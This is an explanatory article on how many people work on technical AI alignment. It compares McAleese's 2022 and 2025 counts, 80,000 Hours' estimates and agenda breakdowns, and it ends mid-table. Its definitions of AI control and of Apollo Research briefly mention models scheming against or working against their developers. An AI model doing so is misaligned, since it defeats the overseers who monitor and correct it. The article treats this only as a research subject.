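# How many people work on technical AI alignment, and on which research agendas?

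## What does a count of alignment researchers measure?

Technical AI alignment research is scientific, engineering or mathematical work whose purpose is to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Since about 2017, researchers and career advisers have tried to count the people who do it full-time, but their totals differ. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the number of technical researchers at about 300, and McAleese's 2025 repeat of the exercise put it at about 600. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the figure as "only a few thousand".

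The totals differ partly because the field has grown, and partly because they cover different groups. The 80,000 Hours guide's figure of a few thousand covers people working on the most important challenges from AI, including the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power, and isn't limited to technical work. But scope can't explain the whole difference, since Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has said that thousands of people work on misalignment alone.

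### Terms

Most estimators count technical AI safety research as a whole, which includes alignment, evaluations, interpretability, robustness (keeping a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs) and related technical work. Some researchers would reserve "alignment" for work on systems more capable than people, but McAleese treats "AI safety" and "AI alignment" as synonyms.

A research agenda is a line of research with its own problem and approach. The main ones in the counts are these:

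- Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained model does from its internal workings, for instance by finding which patterns of activity in a neural network correspond to which concepts.
- People who work on evaluations build tests of what a model can do and of how it behaves when it has the chance to do harm.
- Work on overseeing stronger models, often under the name "scalable oversight", looks for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot check unaided.
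- Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its developers, and design monitoring and restrictions that would keep it from succeeding.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it is for a system to have goals and make decisions; counts often group it with other theory, such as attempts at formal explanations of neural networks.
- Multi-agent researchers study how several AI systems, or AI systems and people, cooperate, bargain and come into conflict.

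A headcount is the number of people who work on alignment, however much time each spends on it. A count of full-time equivalents (FTEs) measures their combined working time. If a full-time week is 40 hours, the number of FTEs is everyone's total weekly hours on alignment divided by 40. Two researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on alignment therefore count as two people in a headcount but as one FTE. A count of only those who work on alignment full-time would include neither of them.

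McAleese promised to count only full-time researchers, but then explained that the goal was to count full-time equivalents (FTEs), because the aim was to estimate research capacity. 80,000 Hours also called FTEs the ideal unit in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, but acknowledged that the number is hard to estimate.

An FTE still measures time, not results. McAleese fitted Lotka's law, a standard rule about scientific productivity, to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Under this law, the number of people who publish X posts is C/Xⁿ, where C is the number who publish one. With C at 80 and n at 2.3, the formula gives about 16 people with two posts and about 6 with three. Most contributors publish little and a few publish a lot, but an FTE count weights them equally if they work the same hours.

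### Four choices behind a total

Every estimator has to decide which work counts, which people count, how to weight their time and what evidence to trust. All four issues came up in a forum argument in mid-2022. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) wrote that only 100 to 200 people did technical safety research full-time. ("EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) Gavin Leech, later a leader of the Shallow Review, a yearly public list of safety agendas, called this a serious undercount. Leech's own incomplete count from two years earlier had already reached 300.

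Much of the gap arose because the two estimates counted different kinds of work. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, pointed out that Leech's 300 included people in strategy and policy, who by Leech's estimate made up half the field. Leaving them out gives about 150, which is in the middle of tlevin's range, though Leech's figure is for a date two years earlier.

It is harder to tell from outside why people do their research than whether it is technical or policy work. McAleese defined AI safety as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes the safety of self-driving cars and bias in algorithms. Under that definition, two people could run the same experiment on the same model and only one would be counted. Tristan Williams, a reader of McAleese's count, doubted for this reason that OpenAI had even ten people fully occupied with long-term risks. Evaluations are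 also hard to classify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2023 that he would class the Alignment Research Center's evaluations work as governance, since it bought time without directly solving the technical problem. McAleese's 2025 list, however, counts evaluators as technical.

Counts also differ in whom they include as researchers. Leech counted 41 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, including PhD students, while tlevin counted 24 staff, even after including visiting fellows and assistants. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Leech counted 34 people and tlevin counted 4. Leech thought he had probably included the institute's research scholars because he expected their programme to grow, which it did not, while tlevin counted only the group doing AI safety research. McAleese uses "researcher" for anyone working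 on AI safety, including scientists, engineers and analysts.

How much time people spent on alignment affected the count almost as much as which people were included. When asked for a current figure, Leech guessed that 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project. tlevin replied that the 100 to 200 figure referred to full-time equivalents (FTEs) and asked for a comparable number. Leech said 350, but warned that it was a "dumb guess". Together, the two guesses imply that the 600 people spent an average of a little under 60% of a working week on alignment. Nobody in the exchange had data on hours, so the conversion from people to FTEs is itself an estimate.

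As for evidence, McAleese ranked four kinds from most to least reliable:

1. web pages on which an organisation lists its researchers
2. asking people who work there
3. collecting the authors of publications and forum posts
4. LinkedIn's figures for the number of employees

The first two sources, which McAleese trusts most, can conflict badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, listed 9 people as research staff. Leech put the number at 40, about four times as many, partly because people with connections there said it had many more staff than its website showed. A third commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought the true number was somewhere in between.

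Author lists include independent researchers, who don't appear on any staff page, but they also include anyone who co-wrote a single safety paper in a year of other work. LinkedIn shows the size of a company, but the estimator has to guess what share of its staff works on safety.

Surveys depend on how people describe themselves. For example, tlevin found that 89 of about 970 attendees at a Boston conference for effective altruists listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. Of the first five in alphabetical order, four were undergraduates and the fifth was a PhD student.

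Some analysts have tracked funding instead of counting people. Sebastian Farquhar did so in a guest post, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017), because he considered funding a little more objective and easier to assess. He found that two institutes spent a total of $1.75 million in 2014, and that more than 50 organisations spent perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. The 2016 figure averages no more than about $130,000 per organisation, perhaps the cost of one researcher, so a list of 50 organisations need not mean a large field. Lists of projects can also indicate how work is divided among agendas. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) sorted the projects offered at four training programmes by research theme. Those projects reflect what mentors want newcomers to work on, which may differ from what established researchers do.

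### The estimates of 2017 to early 2022

The early figures are rough, and their sources often gave no method. One estimate for 2017 is about 30 people, and another is fewer than 100. The estimate of 30 comes from Todd's 2022 Twitter thread, which McAleese summarises. In the thread, Todd put the current number at 100, reasoning that there were about ten groups with about ten researchers each. Commenting on McAleese's work later that year, Todd said the thread had been off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. He now estimated 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely too high than too low.

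The revision changes the estimated growth rate. Going from 30 people to 100 in five years requires annual growth of about 27%, while reaching 300 in the same time requires about 58%.

A figure of about 50 people comes from a Vox article by the journalist Kelsey Piper. McAleese gives it as an estimate for 2020 and tlevin as one for 2018, probably because the article was updated. The EA Handbook (2020) entry *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* links to the original with the date 21 December 2018, and a footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Piper's piece as "2018, updated 2020". A chart that used both estimates would show no growth between 2018 and 2020. Similarly, tlevin gave "fewer than 100" for 2017, while McAleese found the same figure in a presentation about 2021.

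By 2022 the estimates in forum posts had risen a little. One post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field publishes, gave about 150 full-time people, compared with about five a decade earlier. Of these early ranges, only tlevin's 100 to 200 came with its inputs, which were listed in a footnote. They were the "fewer than 100" for 2017, the "around 50" for 2018, a survey in which 430 effective altruists said they worked on AI, and a claim that an introductory course on alignment had close to 100 facilitators. None of these measured the number tlevin wanted to estimate, since the first two were years old, the survey included people in governance, and most of the facilitators did not do technical safety research. tlevin offered the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems about as precise as these sources allow.

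It also means that the early estimates of the field's size (50, 100, 150 and "100 to 200") support one another less than they appear to, because at least one of them partly repeats the others.

### Why people wanted the number

The people who published these figures mostly wanted to show how neglected the work was. Effective altruists choose between problems partly by asking how many others are already working on them, and McAleese's stated reason for counting is that the value of an additional researcher depends on how few there are. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* gives its headcount under the heading "Neglectedness", next to a comparison of about $50 million spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020 with billions spent on making AI more capable. Todd's thread was a reply to people who thought the field was saturated. tlevin hoped to persuade students to try technical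 research, and predicted that the number would still be under 1,000 in a few years.

Precision hardly mattered for that purpose, because a student deciding whether the field has room for one more person would reach the same conclusion whether the count was 100 or 300. McAleese added up a total near 300 but recommended 100 as the conservative order of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, 300 is almost halfway between 100 and 1,000, so the choice could as easily have been 1,000.

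The best-known use of the figures is Aschenbrenner's 2023 comparison of 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 machine learning researchers, or roughly 300 machine learning researchers for every alignment researcher. He took the 300 from McAleese's count and called it plausible "if we're counting generously". He extrapolated the 100,000 from a single conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, which he said had 30,000 attendees in 2021.

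The two numbers in the ratio come from very different procedures. Someone counted the 300 by going through organisations one at a time and including only people whose work aimed at existential risk, whereas the 100,000 includes anyone in machine learning. Todd had used the same round number for researchers who make AI more capable. McAleese objected in a footnote that only people who advance the state of the art should count, and put the total far lower. If that stricter rule left 10,000, the ratio would drop to about 33 to 1. With Todd's earlier figure of 100 alignment researchers and the original 100,000, it would rise to 1,000 to 1. Alignment researchers are a small minority in either case, but definitions alone can change the ratio by a factor of 30.

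A better denominator is possible for at least the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined AI development jobs as those that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. It trained a classifier to find such jobs in American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and used a separate set of employee profiles to estimate the workforce. The classifier found about 1.6 million postings, but these are vacancies over sixteen years rather than people. The definition covers those who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems. Many alignment researchers do at least one of these things, so they would probably be counted in both the numerator and the denominator.

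## How is a count built organisation by organisation?

McAleese's totals of about 300 technical researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025 are both organisational counts. For this kind of count, an estimator lists the organisations that do the work, estimates how many people at each one do it full-time, and adds up the estimates. Outsiders can check each organisation's estimate. Readers did this in the comments on both posts, some of them for their own employers, and their corrections are among the best evidence of how far to trust the totals.

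### The 2022 count

The technical table in McAleese's 2022 post has 22 rows. Each has an estimate, a lower and an upper bound that together form a 95% interval, and a grade for confidence. McAleese preferred staff pages, and otherwise asked employees, counted authors or looked at LinkedIn. For DeepMind, for instance, the author count covered publications with a safety tag. Six of the rows hold well over half of the total:

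| Row | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15 | 150 | Medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 5 | 50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5 | 60 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5 | 40 | Low |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10 | 20 | High |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10 | 5 | 20 | High |
| All 22 rows | 277 | 99 | 558 | Medium |

The largest row, "Other", covers people outside the listed organisations. McAleese first used the number of authors on the Alignment Forum for this row, but a commenter objected that four or five of that year's leading authors already worked at organisations in the table. McAleese then looked up each person who had posted there in roughly the previous six months and kept those who didn't work at a listed organisation. That left about 80 people, or 29% of the total: independent researchers such as John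 Wentworth, participants in training programmes, and master's and PhD students working on safety.

McAleese rounded the 277 up to 300. A second table, for governance, policy and other non-technical work, came to 86, which McAleese rounded up to 100. The combined figure of 400 is 37 higher than the tables' total of 363.

### How wide is the range?

The range of 99 to 558 comes from adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. The true total would be as low as 99 only if every organisation were at its lower bound, and likewise for 558 and the upper bounds. If the errors are unrelated, overestimates for some organisations will often offset underestimates for others, so the total is much less uncertain than the range suggests.

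The usual way to combine unrelated errors is to take the distance from each estimate to its bound, square the distances, add them and take the square root. Going down, the distances are 65 for "Other", 20 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 15 for DeepMind and so on through the 22 rows. Going up, the same three rows have distances of 70, 25 and 40. The results are:

- lower end: 277 − √(65² + 20² + 15² + …) = 277 − 74 = 203
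- upper end: 277 + √(70² + 25² + 40² + …) = 277 + 97 = 374

On this assumption the range is roughly 200 to 375, less than half as wide as the published one. The "Other" row accounts for 78% of the sum of squares on the lower side and about half on the upper side. An exact count for that row would have narrowed the range more than perfect staff lists for all 21 organisations.

But the errors can't be wholly unrelated, because one person made all the estimates with one idea of what counts as safety work. In the non-technical table, McAleese first gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, an estimate of 10 with bounds of 5 and 70. After a commenter pointed out that few of its researchers focused on AI safety, McAleese lowered the estimate to 4, below the original lower bound. The same thing happened with the Future of Life Institute, the Centre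 for the Study of Existential Risk and Epoch AI. All four original estimates were too high because McAleese had made much the same mistake in each, counting people whose main work was something else.

Correlated errors widen the range again. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of rows (where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always move together), the range becomes about 160 to 450. Nobody knows the right correlation, but a value near 0.3 seems more believable than 0 or 1. The range still covers only organisations on the list. McAleese acknowledged that the list was probably incomplete and that the true figure could therefore be higher.

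### The 2025 count

McAleese searched much more widely for organisations in the repeat, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. McAleese also had data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and estimated the organisations' staff from their websites. The list has about 70 technical organisations. Three of them had closed or stopped technical work by 2025, and the rest had 604 FTEs in total.

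When a reader asked how the individual numbers were produced, McAleese answered that they drew on each organisation's team page, its LinkedIn profile, and its publications and their authors, but that the final figure was "an intuitive guess". Consistent with this, some rows in the table look like counts of names, such as 31 for METR, which tests what AI agents can do, 29 for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and 19 for Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. Other rows are round numbers, such as 10 for Redwood Research and 50 for the technical staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which is the largest row (the institute has another 25 staff in the non-technical table). Rows that are multiples of five contain about 390 of the 604 FTEs.

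Unlike the 2022 table, this one has no bounds or confidence grades, so the calculation above can't be repeated for it.

Another version of the post gives 620 active FTEs instead of 604. The difference comes from Apart Research, which runs research sprints and was listed twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader noticed, McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30. This removed 20 FTEs, but the total fell by only 16 because the old total was 4 lower than the sum of its rows. The corrected table still gives the old total of 645 for all organisations, including closed ones, although its rows now add up to 629.

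### Where the extra people came from

Taken at face value, the two counts imply that the field grew from 277 to 604 in three years, or about 30% a year. Matching the rows of the two tables by name gives a less simple picture. The 604 FTEs divide as follows:

- 223 are at organisations that were already in the 2022 table
- 143 are at organisations that, by the dates in the 2025 table, existed by 2022 but weren't in the 2022 table
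- 238 are at organisations founded since then

The organisations named in 2022 had 197 people that year and, as a group, grew by only 13% in three years. Anthropic went from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, while others closed or shrank. Some of the shrinking may not be real. The count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI fell from 25 to 10, but a researcher there told McAleese that 10 was far too low and put technical FTEs at about 18.

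Almost all of the increase therefore comes from rows that are new to the table, but more than a third of the people in those rows work at organisations that were not themselves new. If all 143 of these people had worked there in 2022, and none was already counted under "Other", the 2022 total should have been about 420, and growth since then would be 13% a year instead of 30%.

In the opposite direction, the 2025 table has no "Other" row, so an independent researcher whom McAleese would have counted in 2022 could easily be missing from it. A few individuals, such as Steven Byrnes, have their own rows, and some of the people who were under "Other" in 2022 may now be in the rows for training programmes and university groups.

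The non-technical count grew even faster, from 86 to about 500. As an outside check, McAleese notes that 45 researchers on Google Scholar had the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 had it in 2025, an increase of nearly seven times, compared with nearly six times in the count. But people choose their own tags, and a term can spread faster than the work it describes. The new table also overestimates some organisations. It counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre, but an employee there commented that perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant to the risks McAleese had in mind.

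### Two models of growth

McAleese also wanted to show how the field had grown since it began, but had only each organisation's current size and founding year. He therefore estimated past sizes, using a different rule in each post.

In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its present size. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals rose by 28% a year. In 2025, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation had been its present size since its founding, and the fitted curve rose by 21% a year.

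Google DeepMind's entry shows the effect of the change. The 2025 table gives it 30 FTEs and a founding year of 2010. Under the straight-line rule, it would have had 10 FTEs in 2015 and grown by an average of about 12% a year after that. The new constant-size rule gives it 30 FTEs in every year from 2010 to 2025. Those 30 make up more than half of the new 2015 total of about 50. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research anywhere. McAleese agreed that the total was too high and named the constant-size rule as the cause.

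If organisations never grow, the total can rise only when someone founds a new one. This explains why FTEs and organisations grow at about the same rate in the 2025 post (21% and 24% a year), whereas the number of researchers grows twice as fast as the number of organisations in the 2022 post (28% and 14%).

Applying both rules to the 2025 table shows how much depends on the choice:

| Year | Straight-line growth | Constant size | Count made at the time |
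|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 26 | 108 | none |
| 2022 | 132 | 386 | 277 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | 604 |

Average growth between 2016 and 2025 is about 42% a year under the straight-line rule and 21% under the constant rule, although both use the same organisations and present sizes. The fall from 28% to 21% between the two posts is therefore not evidence that growth slowed.

At least one reader took the 21% at face value, compared it with growth of 30 to 40% a year in AI capabilities research, and inferred that safety was falling behind. That may be true, but the simple growth between McAleese's two counts is 30%, and the fitted rate of 21% is not enough to decide the question.

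Neither rule reproduces the count McAleese made in 2022. The straight-line rule gives no staff in 2022 to organisations founded that year, though McAleese had counted 10 people at each of three of them: Conjecture, the Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research (now FAR.AI). The constant rule gives them their 2025 staff from the day they were founded. In reply to the comment about 2015, McAleese suggested that returning to linear growth would be more realistic, but added that it would fit badly where an organisation grows quickly and then levels off. Only past staff lists for each organisation would solve the problem.

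### How good was the forecast?

The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compares this with the new count of 604 and gives an error of about 20%.

Most of the error came from the starting figure. Working back from 484 at 28% a year gives about 230 researchers in 2022, but the main table had 277. McAleese had fitted the curve to a separate table whose rows add up to 237. That table still had some figures that McAleese had corrected elsewhere after readers' comments, and it had 50 people from the Alignment Forum where the main table had 80 under "Other". Starting from 277 and growing by 28% a year gives 581 for 2025, within 4% of the new count.

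However, the close match is only weak support for the model, because the forecast and the total of 604 cover different lists of organisations. The 604 includes the 143 FTEs at older organisations missing from the 2022 table, and it has no general row for independent researchers.

The 2022 post also has two forecasts for when the field would reach 1,000 technical researchers. The model's forecast was 2028, starting from about 200 people in 2022, while McAleese concluded it would be 2030, starting from about 300. The later date requires growth of only about 16% a year. If the field grew by 21% a year from 604 people in 2025, it would reach 1,000 in 2028.

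### Is the 2025 count too low?

One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up. The 2022 post showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 post showed more than 100 for that year. The commenter suggested that at each update McAleese discovers people who had been doing safety research for years without being on the list. If so, the latest count must also be missing people. Judging by the size of past revisions, the commenter thought the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the count, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

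McAleese called this a good observation and gave two possible reasons for the revisions. The new post included more organisations, and it used a different growth model. Only the first reason supports the commenter's inference, and comparing the two tables can separate the two effects.

For 2016, the year in the commenter's example, the growth model accounts for almost all of the difference. With the straight-line rule, the 2022 inputs give about 25 people in 2016 and the 2025 inputs give about 26, so three years of looking for more organisations added about one person. The other 80 or so appear only when each organisation is counted in 2016 with its 2025 staff.

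The commenter has a better case for 2022, because organisations that existed then but weren't in the table account for 143 FTEs, which is 52% of the 277 that McAleese counted. That is close to the most that the longer list can show. It uses the organisations' 2025 sizes, and they may have been smaller in 2022. At least some of their staff were already counted under "Other", where McAleese had put participants in MATS, which has its own row in 2025. So the omissions that can be traced reach the bottom of the commenter's range at most. The 2025 count may be missing a smaller share, because its search was wider.

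There are better reasons to think that the 2025 count is low. It no longer includes most independent researchers, and it lists 10 technical FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had perhaps 18. Another reader thought that it omitted dozens of organisations doing some safety work. McAleese also accepted that the method counts people at AI safety organisations, and so leaves out researchers elsewhere who work part of their time on safety. None of these gaps comes with a total, so they indicate the direction of the error much better than its size.

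### Staff lists in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the organisational count in 2026. If the 604 FTEs in McAleese's September 2025 count grew by 21 to 30% in a year, there would be about 730 to 780 by September 2026, but this estimate extrapolates from figures with the problems described above. The organisations' staff pages give a partial update.

FAR.AI shows the clearest growth. McAleese's estimates for it were 10 people in 2022 and 15 in 2025. In November 2026, its *Team* page listed 25 people under "Technical Staff", out of about 51 employees. The 25 include an infrastructure engineer, a technical programme manager and a director of special projects, so a strict count of researchers would be a little lower. The other employees work in management, operations, communications, events and programmes, so an estimate based on the whole organisation's size on LinkedIn would be about twice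 the technical figure. Part of the increase from 15 to 25 may not be growth, since McAleese's guess could already have been too low in September 2025.

Apollo Research, which McAleese put at 19, is harder to classify. *About Apollo* uses the title "Member of Technical Staff" for people in infrastructure and security as well as science, and the company now also offers a tool that monitors AI coding agents. Whoever makes the next count will have to decide whether engineers on a commercial monitoring product are doing safety research. McAleese's 2025 table includes several AI security companies, which suggests that these engineers would be included there.

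METR's figures seem to go the opposite way from FAR.AI's. METR lists 25 technical staff in November 2026, compared with McAleese's 31. A real fall is unlikely, because METR hired researchers between March and June and moved some of its infrastructure contractors into full-time roles, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). McAleese's 31 may have included some leadership, operations and policy staff, whom METR lists separately.

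## How did 80,000 Hours arrive at 400 people?

McAleese's totals depend on one person's list of organisations and guesses about their staff. Benjamin Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), written for 80,000 Hours, is the fullest published attempt to combine several counts. Hilton pooled three sources and estimated that there were about 400 FTEs. He thought there was a 90% chance that the true number was between 200 and 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical safety research, and the rest worked on governance, strategy and advocacy.

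### Who counted

Hilton counted researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He left out four groups:

- people still training for such work, even if they saw themselves as on an AI safety career path
- machine learning engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use but that have some other main purpose
- people whose work on AI ethics or wider AI safety helps with existential risk only indirectly
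- people working on neighbouring problems, such as conflict between great powers or how well institutions make decisions

Hilton applied these rules strictly. When a reader of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* asked why so few people worked on the problem, he replied that he wouldn't count even the time he had spent writing that guide. He was less sure whether to count a safety organisation's operations team.

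A commenter on LessWrong, where 80,000 Hours also published the estimate, argued that the phrase "directly working on x-risks" (existential risks) discounts many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people Hilton counted. The commenter was partly worried about tone, since AI researchers who were becoming concerned about powerful AI might take the phrase to mean that they didn't count. But the objection also applies to the measurement, because Hilton's rule, like McAleese's definition, can only use motives to distinguish people who do the same work.

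Hilton's 400 includes only people with a particular aim. The best argument for this rule is that motive affects which problems people choose. Gavin Leech's 2020 post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that much ordinary academic research helps with alignment. A commenter replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else are unlikely to solve its core problems.

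### The AI Watch database

Hilton's first source was AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety that Issa Rice began building in October 2017 with funding from Vipul Naik. The database has no firm criteria for inclusion. Rice generally looks for original public output on AI safety, and a couple of blog posts can be enough, but office managers at safety organisations are also included. If an organisation works on several catastrophic risks, or is trying to build advanced AI, Rice tries to add only the people who work on safety, but adds everyone if there is no way to tell who they are.

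The raw total is therefore much higher than a count of full-time researchers. Leech found 778 names in the database in 2020, many of them inactive or working on existential risk in general. For each organisation in the database, Hilton looked at the total staff, the staff in 2022 and the researchers, then judged how many FTEs worked directly on existential risk. He arrived at 196 for technical work and 151 for governance. The total of 347 is less than half the number of names Leech had found more than two years earlier.

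The database is missing many start and end dates because they are hard to find. If an end date is missing, someone who has left a job still appears among the current staff. If that person moved to another safety organisation, they can be counted twice.

The code repository for AI Watch includes checks for some of these errors. One finds people with the same surname at one organisation, who may be one person under two names, such as "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray". Another finds duplicate job entries, and a third finds people with more than one open-ended position at the same employer. All three work within a single organisation, so they wouldn't catch a person listed at two.

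Gaps in the database also make the count too low. Rice says the missing people are mostly individual researchers, former employees and interns. Hilton acknowledged that the database could make his estimate too high or too low, and his interval for technical work ran from 76 to 536.

### Pooling the three estimates

The second source was Leech's post. Hilton split the organisations it lists into technical and governance groups, adjusted its figure for the share of academic computer science that is relevant, and made a similar estimate for other academic fields. The third source was McAleese's 2022 count, and Hilton made minor changes to how it classified organisations. Hilton's 267 is a little below McAleese's 277, partly because McAleese added two research groups, totalling five people, after Hilton had finished.

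| Source | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |
| Ordinary average | 348 | 111 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of each column, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

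- technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312
- governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which rounds to the published 400, and the technical share is 74%. Ordinary averages would have given a total of 458.

The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average because it depends on the ratios between the estimates, so Leech's high figure of 580 raises it less. Leech's figure is 313 above McAleese's, which is only 71 above AI Watch's, but the corresponding ratios are closer together, at 2.2 and 1.4. If the adapted Leech figure had been twice as high, at 1,160, the ordinary average would have risen from 348 to 541, but the geometric mean only from 312 to 393. This lower sensitivity is sensible when each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

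Even so, without the academic figure, the estimate would have rounded to 300 instead of 400. The geometric means of the other two sources are 229 for technical work and 111 for governance, a total of 340.

It is also the least certain of the three technical figures. Its upper bound is about 15 times its lower bound, compared with 7 times for AI Watch and 5 times for McAleese, yet Hilton gave all three equal weight. Weighting each source by the precision its interval implies would lower the technical figure to about 276 and the total to about 380. That still rounds to 400, so the weights matter less than whether academics are included.

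### How independent were the sources?

The closeness of 196 and 267 is weak support for either figure, because the three counts were not independent. AI Watch and McAleese covered the same main organisations, and Leech had cited AI Watch's 778 names as evidence of the field's size. Hilton then adjusted all three counts to fit his own definition of direct work, so if that definition was too broad or too narrow, all three figures would be off in the same direction. Any organisation that all three missed would also be missing from the pooled figure.

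The published interval seems to allow for this overlap. Hilton assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve). If the three sources share all their errors, pooling them doesn't narrow the range, and the pooled bounds are just the geometric means of the separate bounds: 101 to 818 for technical work and 45 to 265 for governance. If the errors for technical work and governance are unrelated to each other, adding those two ranges gives about 200 to 960, very close to Hilton's 200 to 1,000. If the three sources had been fully independent, the same calculation would have given about 270 to 700. So having three sources instead of one barely narrows the published interval, which is about right given how much they overlap.

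### From 300 to 400

80,000 Hours had published a figure of 300 in August 2022. Hilton made that estimate in three or four hours from AI Watch alone, with a 90% interval of about 100 to 1,500. The organisation changed the figure on its website to 400 on 19 December 2022. Hilton explained that the new figure was meant to be a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers.

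The breakdown supports his account. About two thirds of the original 300, or 200 people, did technical research, and the AI Watch figure in the new version is almost the same, at 196. The estimate for everyone else rose only from 100 to 107. Nearly all of the increase was therefore in technical work, and it came from adding Leech's and McAleese's estimates. A chart of both totals would show the field growing by a third in four months, although only the method had changed.

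80,000 Hours has since gone back to the lower number. Its newer guide, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, gives the organization's 2022 estimate as about 300 and compares it with a 2025 total of 1,100 from McAleese's second count. By those figures, the field nearly quadrupled. It grew by a factor of 2.75 if we start from Hilton's 400, and by about three if we start from McAleese's own combined total for 2022, which was 363. The last comparison at least uses two counts by the same person.

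### The 800 people in complementary roles

Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles. The August guide's examples of such roles include operations management, journalism and earning money to donate, but the estimate covers only support staff at organisations in AI Watch, not journalists or donors.

For each relevant organisation with enough data, Hilton divided the number of researchers in 2022 by the number of staff that year. He averaged these ratios and used their spread to measure the uncertainty. If a share r of staff are researchers, N researchers work alongside N × (1/r − 1) other people. Hilton's mean estimate for these other people was 770 FTEs. With 419 people in direct work, this implies that r is about 35%.

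The 90% interval for the number of support staff was 2 to 2,357, so wide that the central figure means little. It is this wide because the estimate depends on the share of people who are researchers. With 400 researchers, a share of 50% implies 400 support staff, 15% implies almost 2,300, and close to 100% implies almost none. The interval therefore runs from almost everyone being a researcher to only about one person in seven.

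The lower limit can't be right, because McAleese found two support staff in September 2022 at AI Impacts alone, a group with only two researchers. The database is also badly suited to this calculation, since the ratio depends on who was employed in 2022 and many of the dates are missing. Adding the two figures would give a field of 1,200 people, but about two thirds of that total would come from the weakest part of the estimate.

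### Would more work have helped?

Hilton spent about two days on the new estimate and thought that further work wouldn't improve it enough to affect decisions. He wrote that going from 300 to 400 was a large proportional change, but that the field was highly neglected either way. More time wouldn't fix the main errors in the data or settle which definition of direct work was correct. He also hoped that his mistakes would roughly cancel out. This is the least convincing part of his defence, because all three figures depended on his one definition.

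Whether the number was good enough for decisions depends on how many people the field needs. A commenter, Sanjay, pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese answered in October 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed the minimum, judging by the resources similar problems had needed. By that standard, Hilton was right to stop after two days, because even his upper limit of 1,000 was too few.

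The same reasoning is harder to apply now. The current estimate from 80,000 Hours, a few thousand people, is close to McAleese's minimum, so an error of a factor of two could change the conclusion about whether the field is big enough. Todd has said that 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, but that they haven't been published.

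## How many people work on each agenda?

Two public breakdowns divide the field by research agenda. McAleese's 2025 count assigns each organisation a single category, so everyone who works there is counted under it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the number of FTEs on most agendas, regardless of where those people work, and one researcher can appear under several agendas.

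The two breakdowns aren't wholly independent, because McAleese and four others wrote the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024; the first two names are forum usernames).

### One category per organisation

McAleese published his category totals only as charts, but readers can calculate them from the underlying table. The last column of the table below excludes the three inactive organisations and counts Apart Research once, at 30 FTEs.

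| Category | Organisations | FTEs, all rows | FTEs, active organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 16 | 220 | 190 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 100 |
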